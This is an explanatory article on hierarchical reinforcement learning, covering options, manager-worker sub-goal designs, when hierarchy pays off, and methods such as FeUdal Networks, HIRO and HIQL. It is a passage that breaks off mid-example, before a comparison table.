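# Hierarchical reinforcement learning and agents that set their own sub-goals

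## What sub-goals are and how a hierarchical agent uses them

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a long task by working through shorter ones. The agent has at least two levels. The upper level, called the manager, picks a sub-goal, which is an intermediate target that usually takes several actions to reach. The lower level, called the worker, takes the basic actions and earns reward for reaching the sub-goal. Planning programs grouped actions into larger units in the early 1970s, and researchers gave the idea its standard form in reinforcement learning during the 1990s.

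Suppose an owner tells a household robot to clear the table and run the dishwasher. The robot can act only by turning its motors, and moving one plate takes thousands of small turns. A sensible plan would instead use larger steps, such as "go to the table", "pick up a plate" and "open the dishwasher", each of which is a sub-goal.

### The reinforcement learning underneath

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for the robot, the positions of its joints and of the plates) and takes an action, such as a small turn of each motor. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action,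 not on earlier ones, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model in the field. A real robot with a camera seldom observes the complete state, so designers often give the agent some memory.

The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, a sum of all later rewards in which distant ones count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward at step 100 counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward at step 500 counts for less than 1%.

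The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s onward under a given policy, and q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Many learning methods use experience to improve estimates of these values and choose the action with the highest estimated q(s, a).

Long tasks make learning hard in two ways. The first is exploration, or deciding what to try. If loading the dishwasher takes ten correct choices in a row, each from four possibilities, a robot choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the only reward comes at the end, the robot can't tell which failed attempts were close. The second is credit assignment, or working out afterwards which choices mattered. If a plate slips at step 480, the cause may be a bad grip at step 310, but the reward doesn't identify that step. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues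 (2025) argue in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, that a hierarchy can help with both problems because the agent tries out and judges whole stretches of behaviour instead of single movements.

### Options: behaviour that lasts several steps

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave "a stretch of behaviour" an exact meaning. They called it an option, and it has three parts:

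- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, where β(s) is the probability that the option stops on arriving in state s.

Their examples are skills a household robot might need. An option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a termination condition that is met when the door is open, and an initiation set of states in which a door is present. An option for docking with a battery charger might start only where the charger is in sight, and stop when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. This saves the builder some work, because the docking policy doesn't have to handle states where the charger is out of sight.

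An option cannot give up after thirty seconds if its termination condition depends only on the current state. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow an option's policy and termination condition to depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Klissarov and colleagues mention a way to limit duration without tracking time. The option stops with probability 1/H at every step, so it lasts H steps on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists thresholds, learned distributions over durations, and stopping when a particular event occurs.

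A basic action is also an option that can start wherever the action is available and always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and long routines.

Once the agent chooses among options, its decisions no longer come at regular intervals. "Close the dishwasher" might take 12 steps and "fetch the plates" 200. This can be modeled as a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), which is like an MDP except that the time between decisions varies. An SMDP requires, for every state and choice, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability for where the agent ends up and how long that takes. Sutton and colleagues proved that any MDP with a fixed set of options yields an SMDP, as long as the agent runs each option until it terminates. This holds because what an option does depends only on the state where it started and on events since then, so its outcome and duration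 have well-defined probabilities given that starting state.

The practical benefit is that the standard learning methods carry over almost unchanged. In Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values Q, the agent updates its estimate for option o in state s when the option ends:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here k is the number of steps the option took, r is the discounted reward collected during those steps, s′ is the state where the option stopped, and α sets the size of the correction. The maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. When k = 1, this update is the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

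Sutton and colleagues showed the effect in a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each move went in the intended direction two times out of three and otherwise slipped in one of the other directions. They supplied eight options, two per room, each of which walked the agent to one of the room's exits. They computed the value of every cell by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each cell's value from the values of the places the agent can reach next. The goal was in a hallway. With only single moves available, correct values spread from the goal by one cell per round. With the hallway options, all the cells in the adjoining rooms had accurate values after one round, and the whole grid did after two.

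The authors call that a favourable case because some of the options end at the goal. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could never fully solve the task because those options lead only to hallways. Adding the single moves back fixed this, and by the fourth round the values were close to correct everywhere. In their learning experiment, agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode, but when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent that had only hallway options did worst in the long run. A poor set of options can rule out the best behaviour, while a flat agent, which chooses a basic action at every step and has no sub-goals, can eventually do as well as any agent with options.

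### Manager, worker and goal space

Eight options for four rooms are easy to write by hand, but a house has far more possible targets, such as every position of every plate, and a separate policy for each would be impractical. The usual solution is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), a rule for choosing actions that takes the current goal g as an extra input. One neural network can then handle many goals, and training it to reach one shelf may help it reach the shelf above.

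Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a clear example of the two-level design with a simulated four-legged robot. (The words "manager" and "worker" come from feudal reinforcement learning, an earlier design of the same family.) Every c steps the manager issues a goal in the form of a desired change in the robot's position and limbs. The worker sees the state and the goal and chooses the motor commands. Its reward at each step is the negative of the distance still to go:

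r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

Suppose the household robot's manager sets a goal of moving two metres towards the sink, and the robot rolls half a metre. The worker's reward for that step is −1.5, and the goal for the next step shrinks to the remaining 1.5 metres, so that the target stays at the same point in the room.

The manager therefore learns from the environment's reward for the task, summed over the c steps, while the worker learns from an intrinsic reward that the agent computes itself. The worker can start learning from the first step, long before the task reward provides useful guidance. This separation is much of the design's appeal, but it also means that if the manager picks bad sub-goals, the worker can reach all of them without completing the task.

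The number of steps for which the manager keeps a sub-goal, c in this design, is the commitment length. Choosing it is a separate problem. In a task of 500 steps with a commitment length of 10, the manager decides at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on, making 50 decisions in total. The worker still takes 500 actions, but in stretches of 10, each with its own target. If the task ends with a broken plate, there are 50 manager decisions to examine, compared with 500 decisions for a flat agent. These figures are typical of the field. Nachum and colleagues ran episodes of 500 steps, and the upper level of an older hierarchical method they tested for comparison chose a new skill every 10 steps.

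Under the SMDP rule above, the factor γᵏ counts basic steps, so when γ = 0.99, a reward at step 500 keeps less than 1% of its weight at the manager's first decision, the same as for a flat agent. Nachum and colleagues instead add up the rewards within each stretch and use 0.99 at both levels, so the manager's discount applies once per decision. Over 50 decisions, a reward in the final stretch keeps about 61% of its weight. This manager gives much more weight to distant rewards, partly because it has a different objective, and anyone comparing it with a flat agent should take that into account.

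The goal space is the set of sub-goals that the manager can choose from. It may consist of states or directions, as with the four-legged robot, or of learned codes, sentences or programs. Recent household robots use different kinds of goal space. *Pixel* (2026) describes a general-purpose mobile robot whose upper level, the commercial vision-language model Gemini 3.5 Flash, turns the user's request into a sequence of skills from a fixed library. Each skill comes with one fixed instruction for the lower level and a visual description of what completion looks like. This is close to an option, because the instruction selects the policy and the visual test serves as the termination condition β. The model may not write its own low-level instructions, so its goal space is limited to the skills in the library. *TGPO* (2026), a method for planning robot tasks, expresses sub-goals as logical conditions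 that a program can check, written in a formal planning language with 28 predicates.

Expressing sub-goals as sentences gives a much larger goal space, at least in principle. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated home robot whose planner passes sub-tasks in words to a lower-level policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movement. The simulator queries the planner every 5 seconds, and the planner may issue a new sub-task, continue the present one, wait or end the episode. In one version it can also operate appliances over the network. When people steered the robot through these tasks by remote control, a task took 130.5 seconds and 9.9 sub-tasks on average, or about 13 seconds per sub-task. At that pace, a planner queried every 5 seconds should mostly answer "continue", so the commitment length is separate from the interval between queries.

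Pyo and colleagues tested two lower-level policies, each alone, with a planner, and with a planner that had network access. None of the six combinations completed any of the 120 test episodes. Even when the researchers supplied correct plans and network access, over 90% of the failed attempts stalled at driving to a place, grasping an object or handling a door. A planner can set any sentence as a sub-goal, but the sub-goal is useful only if the lower level can reach it. The planners also fell short, and the best of them completed only 57.3% of its plan even with a perfect executor in place of the robot's body. The lower-level policies learned from human demonstrations rather than from reward, so the system has the structure of a manager and a worker but does not use reinforcement learning. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the upper level alone, using a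 benchmark of long household tasks that abstracts away low-level control. A good score on it is therefore evidence about planning but not about grasping.

### Four kinds of top-level objective

So far, we have assumed that the manager has something to aim for. The amount varies a good deal, and the same robot can illustrate the range.

The easiest case is a clear and frequent reward. The owner might reward the robot at every step according to how close the plates are to the dishwasher rack. Nachum and colleagues trained their four-legged robot in mazes with a similar reward, the negative of its distance from the target at each step. A robot can still make mistakes with this kind of reward. In one maze, a movable block stands in the way, and a robot that heads straight for the target pushes the block along until it seals the path. The robot has to go around to the left first and shove the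 block aside. Similarly, the household robot might press a plate against the closed dishwasher door, because that is as near to the rack as it can get without first putting the plate down.

A clear but rare reward is harder. Here the robot receives +1 when the dishwasher is running with all the plates inside, and zero until then. The four-room grid had a similar reward, with +1 at the goal and zero elsewhere. Success is easy to judge, and the only difficulty is exploration, because a robot that has never succeeded has no reward to learn from. Sub-goals such as "door open" have to give it intermediate steps to learn from.

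A vague instruction such as "make the house nicer" sets an open-ended objective, with no fixed end state and no agreed test of success. One member of the household may like the vase on the table while another wants it gone. An informally worded objective is not necessarily vague, since "get all the dirty dishes out of sight and washed" is still easy to check. *TGPO* includes the example of a request for a "classy dinner atmosphere", which the model turns into a procedure for choosing and arranging items on a dining table. A program cannot check whether the table is classy the way it can check whether a given fork is on it, and the model had already settled on a meaning for "classy" when it chose the items. A designer could have a second model score the room for niceness at every step. This would give the robot a clear and frequent reward, but the reward would reflect the scorer's idea of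 nice, which may differ from the owner's.

In the last case, the family leaves for a month and the robot has neither a reward nor an instruction. An agent that generates, selects and practises its own goals in such conditions is called autotelic. The worker can learn to reach sub-goals without any reward from the environment. Sutton and colleagues had an agent wander at random through the four rooms with every reward set to zero, and gave each hallway option a value of +1 for ending at its own hallway and 0 for ending anywhere else outside the room. The agent learned to reach the hallways from that wandering alone, and its estimates steadily approached the ideal values. But the researchers had picked the hallways, and they wrote that they "do not address the larger question of the source of the subgoals".

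With either kind of clear reward, the agent only has to work out how to get it. If the agent has a vague instruction or none at all, it must also decide what counts as success. If one robot spent the month learning to open every drawer and another learned to stack the chairs, both would have met their own goals, and there would be no task reward to rank them by.

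## Deciding whether a hierarchy is worth its cost

Before working out how to train a manager, a designer has to decide whether to use one. A flat agent can eventually do just as well, so the main reason to use a hierarchy is that it may help the agent reach a good policy with less experience or computation, depending on the task.

### What a hierarchy can gain and lose

Klissarov and colleagues credit hierarchies with gains in exploration, credit assignment, transfer and planning. Exploration improves partly because the agent keeps up one behaviour for a while. An agent that steps left or right at random typically ends up about 22 steps from its start after 500 steps. If it picks a new random direction only every 10 steps, it typically ends up about 71 steps away. Skills also transfer, so a robot that can open the dishwasher can learn to open the oven faster. Planning becomes more reliable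 because a model that predicts where a 10-step skill ends can cover 500 steps in 50 predictions, which leaves fewer chances for errors to build up.

A hierarchy can also prevent an agent from finding the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A rigid door-opening skill fails on it, while a more flexible low-level policy could have opened it. Choosing a skill also takes computation, sometimes a lot if the manager is a language model. Running each skill for longer means the agent chooses less often, but it then responds late when conditions change.

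Finding the skills can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent, which Klissarov and colleagues call a common pitfall. The skills then have to save enough on later tasks to make up for the search. If the search takes 10,000 episodes and each later task then takes 400 fewer, the builder breaks even at the 25th task. Recorded data or a pretrained model can reduce the experience and computation needed for the search.

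### A worked example

A task with 20 steps and four possible actions at each step has 4²⁰ action sequences, about 1.1 trillion. If a manager instead chooses one of four sub-goals for each of four five-step segments, there are 4⁴ = 256 sub-goal sequences, few enough to try them all.

The smaller number applies only if the worker can already reach all four sub-goals and some sequence of them solves the task. If the worker can't reach them yet, it has 16 legs to learn, four from the start and twelve between sub-goals. A five-step leg has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible action sequences, so trying them all on every leg takes about 16,000 attempts, still a tiny fraction of a trillion. But if no sequence of the sub-goals solves the task, all 256 sequences fail and more practice won't help. Most of the saving therefore comes from having the right four sub-goals.

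The trillion figure also slightly overstates the difficulty for flat agents, because they don't learn by trying whole sequences. In a grid of 104 cells, a Q-learning agent with four actions has only 416 values to learn. The size of the search matters mostly before the agent's first success.

Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, for deterministic environments with rare rewards. Their results suggest that skills help exploration more than learning from experience the agent already has. Skills also help less when solutions are hard to compress. The example above compresses well, because 20 actions shrink to four choices. If the solutions had no recurring sequences of moves, no small set of skills would shorten them, and the extra choices could slow learning.

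### When parts of the problem repeat

Recurring pieces are also central to the analysis by Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They cut the states of an MDP into blocks, each of which becomes a small problem with its own exits. Three numbers describe the cut:

- M, the number of states in the largest block, counting its exits;
- K, the number of different kinds of block;
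- |E|, the total number of exit states.

The hierarchy helps a great deal if M × K is far below the total number of states, |S|, and |E| is also small compared with |S|.

Their example is a robot that collects rubbish in a building. Suppose the building has 100 rooms with 48 positions each, so |S| = 4,800. Each room has two exits into neighbouring rooms, so M = 50, and there are four types of room, so K = 4. M × K is therefore 200, and there are at most 200 exit states.

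Wen and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward an agent loses over T episodes compared with acting optimally from the start. Their agent draws a plausible model of the environment from its current beliefs before each episode and follows a plan for that model. Without knowledge of the blocks, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the upper bound on its regret is

H^1.5 · |S| · √(|A|T)

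where H limits the average length of an episode and |A| is the number of actions. Knowing the blocks replaces |S| with M√K. In the building that is 100 instead of 4,800, so the bound shrinks 48-fold.

Only part of this reduction comes from repetition. Even if all 100 rooms were different, M√K would be 500, far less than 4,800, because the hierarchical agent would have a built-in constraint that an action in one room can't move it to a distant one. A designer could build the same constraint into a flat agent.

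Planning also takes less computation. With four actions and two options per room type, one for each door, their formula gives 576 times less computation than planning over every position, though the resulting plan may be somewhat worse than the best one. All of these figures assume that the agent knows the blocks, and which ones are alike, before it starts, so they leave out the work of finding a correct hierarchy.

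### When options get in the way

Even a correct hierarchy can make an agent perform worse. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used the four-room grid, with a start in the upper left room and a goal near the lower right corner. They gave one agent the single moves plus four perfect options, one for walking to each doorway from anywhere else in the grid. It did worse than an agent with no options.

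The options hinder the agent before its first success. All values start at zero, so the agent chooses at random, and every time it draws an option it walks to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. With four single moves and four options available, the chance of drawing five single moves in a row is about 1 in 32, and those moves must also be in the right directions. The hallway options of Sutton and colleagues did speed up learning, perhaps partly because each worked only within one room.

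Jong and colleagues found that the agent beat the plain learner if it received the options only after 20 episodes, or if it couldn't use them in the room with the goal. The second fix requires knowing which room that is. They also tested an agent with fewer choices, which could use only options outside that room and only single moves inside it. It learned very quickly because it made decisions in just a quarter of the grid's cells.

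Their other experiments give builders reason to doubt apparent gains from options. Many methods learn their options by experience replay, storing past steps and learning from them repeatedly. A flat agent with the same amount of replay improved just as much as the agent with options. When all initial value estimates were too high, which pushes an agent to try everything systematically, options made no difference, even when one of them led straight to the goal.

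### Where the gain comes from

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied the benefits of hierarchy on tasks much more complex than a 104-cell grid. They used the simulated four-legged robot and the manager-worker design from 2018. The robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target, with and without a maze. Over 10 million training steps, the hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

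Sub-goals might help by making learning easier, because "go to that spot" is easier to evaluate than a set of joint torques, or they might only improve exploration. Researchers first separated the number of steps the manager commits to a sub-goal when acting from the number it uses when learning from stored experience. Both are 10 in the standard agent. For learning, any length above 1 worked about equally well. For acting, longer commitments helped on three of the four tasks, but an agent that chose a new sub-goal at every step still did better than a flat one.

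Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It controlled the joints directly and got 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. If sub-goals made the learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have done worse. With rewards summed over three steps at a time, it matched the hierarchical agent on every task except the corridor, where it did slightly worse. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but only its own experience still failed.

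That suggested the hierarchy helped by improving exploration, so Nachum and colleagues built agents without a manager that explore somewhat as a hierarchy does. *Explore & Exploit* trains one policy for the task reward and another for walking to randomly chosen locations. Every few steps, it randomly picks one of them to control the robot, with an 80% chance of picking the task policy. *Switching Ensemble* trains five policies for the task reward and regularly picks one at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse on pushing the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse on the task with the obstacle.

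This is good evidence that these tasks don't need a manager. It is weaker evidence against sub-goals, since Explore & Exploit still includes practice at reaching places, and the researchers chose its goal space (horizontal position) by hand. They also did not test transfer. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a reason not to dismiss hierarchy's possible benefits for learning. It compares a hierarchical form of Q-learning with flat agents after removing any advantage in exploration, generalisation or transfer, and the hierarchical agent still does better.

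### Distant goals from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training, so it can't benefit from better exploration. OGBench is a benchmark for the goal-reaching form of this problem, with mazes to cross and objects to rearrange. The score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. A hierarchy greatly improves scores in the largest mazes, although the 2019 experiments suggested it would have little to offer in this setting.

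The reference point is HIQL (Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning), which Park and colleagues published in 2023. It learns one value function V(s, g), which is higher the closer state s is to goal g, and trains both levels with it. The manager imitates recorded jumps of k steps, and the worker imitates recorded single actions. Both give more weight to examples that made progress:

- manager's weight: exp(β[V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g)])
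- worker's weight: exp(β[V(sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ)])

Here β sets how strongly progress counts. To see why this helps, suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and γ = 0.99. At 500 steps from the goal, one step in the right direction raises the true value by less than 0.007, so a small estimation error can send a flat agent the wrong way. A 25-step jump toward the goal raises it by 0.19. For a worker 25 steps from its sub-goal, one step toward it raises the value by 0.79.

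Three methods from 2026 build on HIQL. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026) merges manager and worker into one network that produces a chain of sub-goals, farthest first, and then an action. In *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, He and colleagues, 2026), the manager replaces a distant goal with nearer ones until one is probably within the worker's reach. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (Jawaid, 2026) keeps a manager like HIQL's but has the worker choose two to five actions at once.

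| Task (success rate, %) | Best without sub-goals | HIQL | Choi and colleagues | Ke and colleagues | Jawaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, giant maze | 68 | 46 | 79 | 82 | 80 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 16 | 65 | 78 | 68 | 68 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 4 | 12 | – | 42 | 33 |
| Unlock, open, place and close | 76 | 38 | 78 | 62 | 65 |
| One cube, noisy recordings | 99 | 41 | 97 | – | – |
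| Two cubes, play recordings | 40 | 6 | – | 4 | – |
| 4×6 puzzle | 16 | 4 | – | – | 1 |

Jawaid ran four random seeds per method and the others ran eight, so gaps of a few points between columns mean little. The 76 and the 16 are results for Decoupled Q-Chunking, which has no manager but commits to five actions at a time, so it isn't strictly a flat agent.

The case for sub-goals is clear for walking robots in giant mazes but less clear for the point mass, where QRL, a flat method, scores 68 and the hierarchical method HIQL scores 46. QRL forces its distance estimates to obey the triangle inequality (a detour can't be shorter than the direct route), so better distance estimates can provide some of the benefit of a hierarchy. With the four-legged robot, though, QRL scores only 14.

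Flat learning easily beats HIQL on the cube tasks. Choi and colleagues close that gap, but their sub-goals may not be the only reason. When they replaced their network with a Transformer and kept the chain of sub-goals, the one-cube score fell from 97 to 19. Their more informative experiment varies the number of sub-goals within the same network. With no sub-goals, the four-legged robot did badly in the large and giant mazes, and two sub-goals worked best in the giant one. One sub-goal was best for the two-cube and unlock-and-open tasks, and adding more made performance worse on both.

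### Weaknesses of two-level designs

Choi and colleagues attribute HIQL's trouble with cubes to the split between the levels. The worker receives only the sub-goal, not the final goal, so it pursues the sub-goal even when the manager has picked a bad one. The levels also train on separate objectives, so a correction at one level doesn't reach the other. Finally, Choi and colleagues argue that a single sub-goal gives too little guidance for a task with several stages to coordinate.

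Ke and colleagues object to placing sub-goals at a fixed distance. They model a manager that compares a spot k steps nearer the goal with one k steps further away, using distance estimates that get noisier with distance. If the typical error is 10% of the distance and k is 25, the manager almost never picks the wrong spot at 100 steps from the goal, but it does so about 24% of the time at 500 steps and 36% at 1,000. Adding refinements doesn't solve this by itself. When they forced their own manager to refine every goal exactly three times, success in the point-mass maze fell from 82% to 17%.

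Jawaid is concerned that HIQL's worker still learns one step at a time, so errors accumulate on the way to each sub-goal. If each update adds an error of at most ε, a flat learner 400 steps from the goal can be off by 400ε. Placing sub-goals 20 steps apart cuts this to 40ε, because errors then accumulate over 20 manager updates and 20 worker updates. If the worker also chooses five actions at once, the best sub-goal spacing lowers the total to about 18ε. This is a simplified model, and Jawaid notes that two levels only reduce the accumulation of error.

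*Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that HIQL's policies are Gaussian, so they have a single peak. If half the recorded trajectories pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, a manager with such a policy may choose a sub-goal at the pillar.

### Keeping the hierarchy only for training

Some of these problems shrink if the agent uses sub-goals in training and drops them afterwards. SAW, a 2026 method by Zhou and Kao, trains a flat policy with help from policies that follow sub-goals. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, SAW scores 73 to HIQL's 65 in the four-legged robot's giant maze, and 77 to HIQL's 41 on the task with one cube.

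Koirala and Fleming (2025), in *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning*, train one network to take the manager's step, the worker's step, and both in a single pass. Only the single pass runs when the agent acts. This flat policy averages 54.4 over 16 OGBench mazes, against 50.9 for HIQL. It leads by 54.9 to 40.3 on the eight point-mass mazes but trails by 61.6 to 54.0 on the eight with the four-legged robot. Koirala and Fleming warn that dropping the hierarchy may hurt performance on very long tasks. The builder still has to find sub-goals for training, so the method mainly saves computation when the agent acts.

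### A short test

1. Train a strong flat agent first. Give it experience replay, multi-step rewards and exploration that sticks with one behaviour for a while. With recorded data, also try a method that outputs short runs of actions. If one of these works, stop there.
2. If they all fail, find out why. When the agent can explore, train a flat agent partly on a hierarchical agent's experience. If it then succeeds, exploration was the problem, and a simpler fix than a manager may do. With recorded data, compare success on near and distant goals. Failure only on distant ones favours sub-goals, whereas failure on near ones points to basic control, which a manager won't fix.
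3. Choose the sub-goals by hand for a few episodes. Check that the worker can reach them and that reaching them completes the task. Keep single actions available near the goal.
4. Add the cost of finding the sub-goals to the hierarchical agent's bill, divide it by the number of tasks that will reuse them, and compare the total with the flat agent's.

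## Training the manager and the worker together

A hierarchical agent has two policies to train, and each depends on the other. The manager can't learn which sub-goals are useful until the worker can reach some of them, and the worker can't practise without sub-goals. When an attempt fails, the agent has to work out whether the manager chose a poor sub-goal or the worker failed to reach a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a second credit-assignment problem, in addition to finding the step that led to the bad outcome.

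### Two rules from 1993

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early way to train managers and workers together. They modelled their agent on a feudal estate with several levels of managers, where each level sets tasks for the one below and rewards it.

Under their rule of reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its command, whether or not the command helps with the task. For example, if the household robot's manager asks for a cup and the worker brings a plate, the worker gets no reward, even if the owner wanted a plate. It would have been rewarded for bringing the cup, even though the cup was useless. This settles the question of blame, because each level is judged only on its own job.

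Under their other rule, information hiding, each level receives only the information it needs for its own choices, so it has fewer situations to learn about. The manager might receive the room the robot is in but not the angle of its elbow. The worker receives its command but not the larger task behind it.

Dayan and Hinton tried this on a maze of 32 × 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then divided each quarter again, and so on. A manager at each scale could send the agent north, south, east or west, or tell the level below to search for the goal inside the current region. At first the feudal agent was slower than ordinary Q-learning, because it wasted many moves on commands that were impossible or pointless. Later it learned much faster, since it could decide that the goal lay in another part of the maze and go straight there. The same thing happened after they moved the goal.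 In tests on mazes of different sizes, the advantage appeared earlier in the more complex ones. They had hardly tuned either agent, so they advised caution in interpreting the results.

Both rules have drawbacks. The worker has to learn to carry out every command its manager might give, including useless ones. A worker that knew more of the plan could sometimes take a shortcut. Choi and colleagues' complaint about HIQL, whose worker never sees the final goal, is essentially about information hiding. Dayan and Hinton's more serious worry was that the manager's coarse view can leave out details that determine what happens next. The manager's problem is then no longer an MDP, and it may have no solution.

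### The same sub-goal, different results

Suppose the sink is five metres away, and a half-trained worker covers only about 60% of any distance it is given. The manager learns to command eight metres, which brings the robot to the sink. After more training, the worker covers all eight metres and hits the wall. The value the manager had learned for that command is now wrong, even though the house and the command are the same.

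Joint training is unstable because the manager and the worker each change the problem the other is learning to solve. The manager's action is to issue a sub-goal g in state sₜ, and the result is the state k steps later. The probability of each result, P(sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ, g), depends on the worker's policy as well as on the environment, so it shifts with every update to the worker. An MDP requires these probabilities to be fixed. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) identifies another source of instability. The worker adds random noise to its actions to explore, so even between updates the same sub-goal can lead to different places. The sub-goals the worker needs to practise also change as the manager learns.

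The problem is worst when the agent reuses old data. An on-policy method learns from fresh experience and then discards it, so its data roughly match the current worker, but the method needs a lot of experience. An off-policy method uses experience replay, so its stored data may still show the worker moving five metres when asked for eight, long after the worker has stopped responding that way.

One solution is to keep the worker fixed. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a worker that doesn't learn, so the manager's problem is fixed from the start. That works if someone can write a good controller by hand. In 2018, Nachum and colleagues tried fixing a learned worker. They trained it on random sub-goals for two million steps, froze it, and then trained the manager alone. This clearly helped on a simple task, collecting apples and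 avoiding bombs, where the robot needs similar movements throughout. It hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where different stages require different skills and a worker benefits from learning as the manager takes it to new places.

The problem also appears in robots that learn from recordings. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes managers and workers that fail to coordinate because they were trained separately on the same fixed data. The paper's method runs the two together, keeps the successful attempts and retrains both on them, so the manager learns from sub-goals that its own worker has reached.

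### FeUdal Networks: sub-goals as directions

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the feudal idea to neural networks that play video games from the screen image. Their agent works as follows:

1. A shared network summarises the image. The manager turns the summary into a state vector sₜ, a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns for itself.
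2. The manager outputs a sub-goal gₜ, which is a direction in that learned space with no particular distance attached.
3. The worker adds up the manager's recent directions and combines the total with its own view of the screen to get a probability for each action. The researchers built this step so that the worker can't learn to ignore the manager altogether.

The worker's intrinsic reward measures how well the agent's movement matched the directions of the past k steps, with k = 10:

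rₜ = (1/k) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

The cosine is 1 if the two directions agree, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the manager asks for the direction (1, 0) and the agent moves by (2, 1), the cosine is 2/√5, or about 0.89. Moving by (20, 10) would give the same cosine.

The manager learns by a different rule:

∇gₜ = (Rₜ − Vₜ) ∇cos(sₜ₊ₖ − sₜ, gₜ)

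Here Rₜ is the return the agent received and Vₜ is the manager's prior estimate of it. The update turns gₜ towards the direction in which the agent moved if the return was higher than estimated, and away from it if the return was lower. The worker's individual actions don't appear in the formula, which relies on the assumption that the worker moves roughly in the direction the manager sets. The worker's own reward makes that assumption more accurate as training goes on.

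Training both levels as one large network on the task reward would be simpler, but Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that gₜ would then lose its meaning and become just another internal signal. Their agent did much worse when they trained it that way. It also did worse when sub-goals were positions instead of directions. They reason that a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and that one direction can be useful in many places. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, one of the learned behaviours was to swim up for air.

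FeUdal Networks relaxes reward hiding. Its worker maximises the task reward plus a weighted share of the intrinsic reward. A worker trained on only the intrinsic reward did worse than the full version, but better than the other reduced versions.

The full agent cleared the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, in under 200 million steps, while a flat agent with memory needed more than 300 million. The flat agent did better on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*.

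### HIRO: rewriting old sub-goals

In 2018, Nachum and colleagues gave their four-legged robot simpler sub-goals, which were changes in its raw coordinates, and used the distance reward described earlier. Their method is called HIRO, for hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction, and the correction is its main contribution.

HIRO stores what the manager asked for, what the worker did, the task reward and where the robot ended up. Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO looks for the sub-goal that would make today's worker most likely to take the recorded actions, and writes that into the record in place of the original. It scores each candidate g̃ by

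score(g̃) = −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is the action recorded at step i, μ is the current worker's policy and g̃ᵢ is what remains of the candidate sub-goal at that step. Higher scores are better, and a score of zero means that the current worker would have done exactly the same.

Suppose the manager set a sub-goal of moving (5, 0), and an early version of the worker took two steps, (1.5, 0.5) and then (0.5, 0.5), for a total of (2, 1). For simplicity, suppose also that the current worker covers half the remaining distance at each step. Given the original sub-goal, its first move would be (2.5, 0). After the recorded first step, (3.5, −0.5) would remain, so its second move would be (1.75, −0.25). The table compares the original sub-goal with three other candidates.

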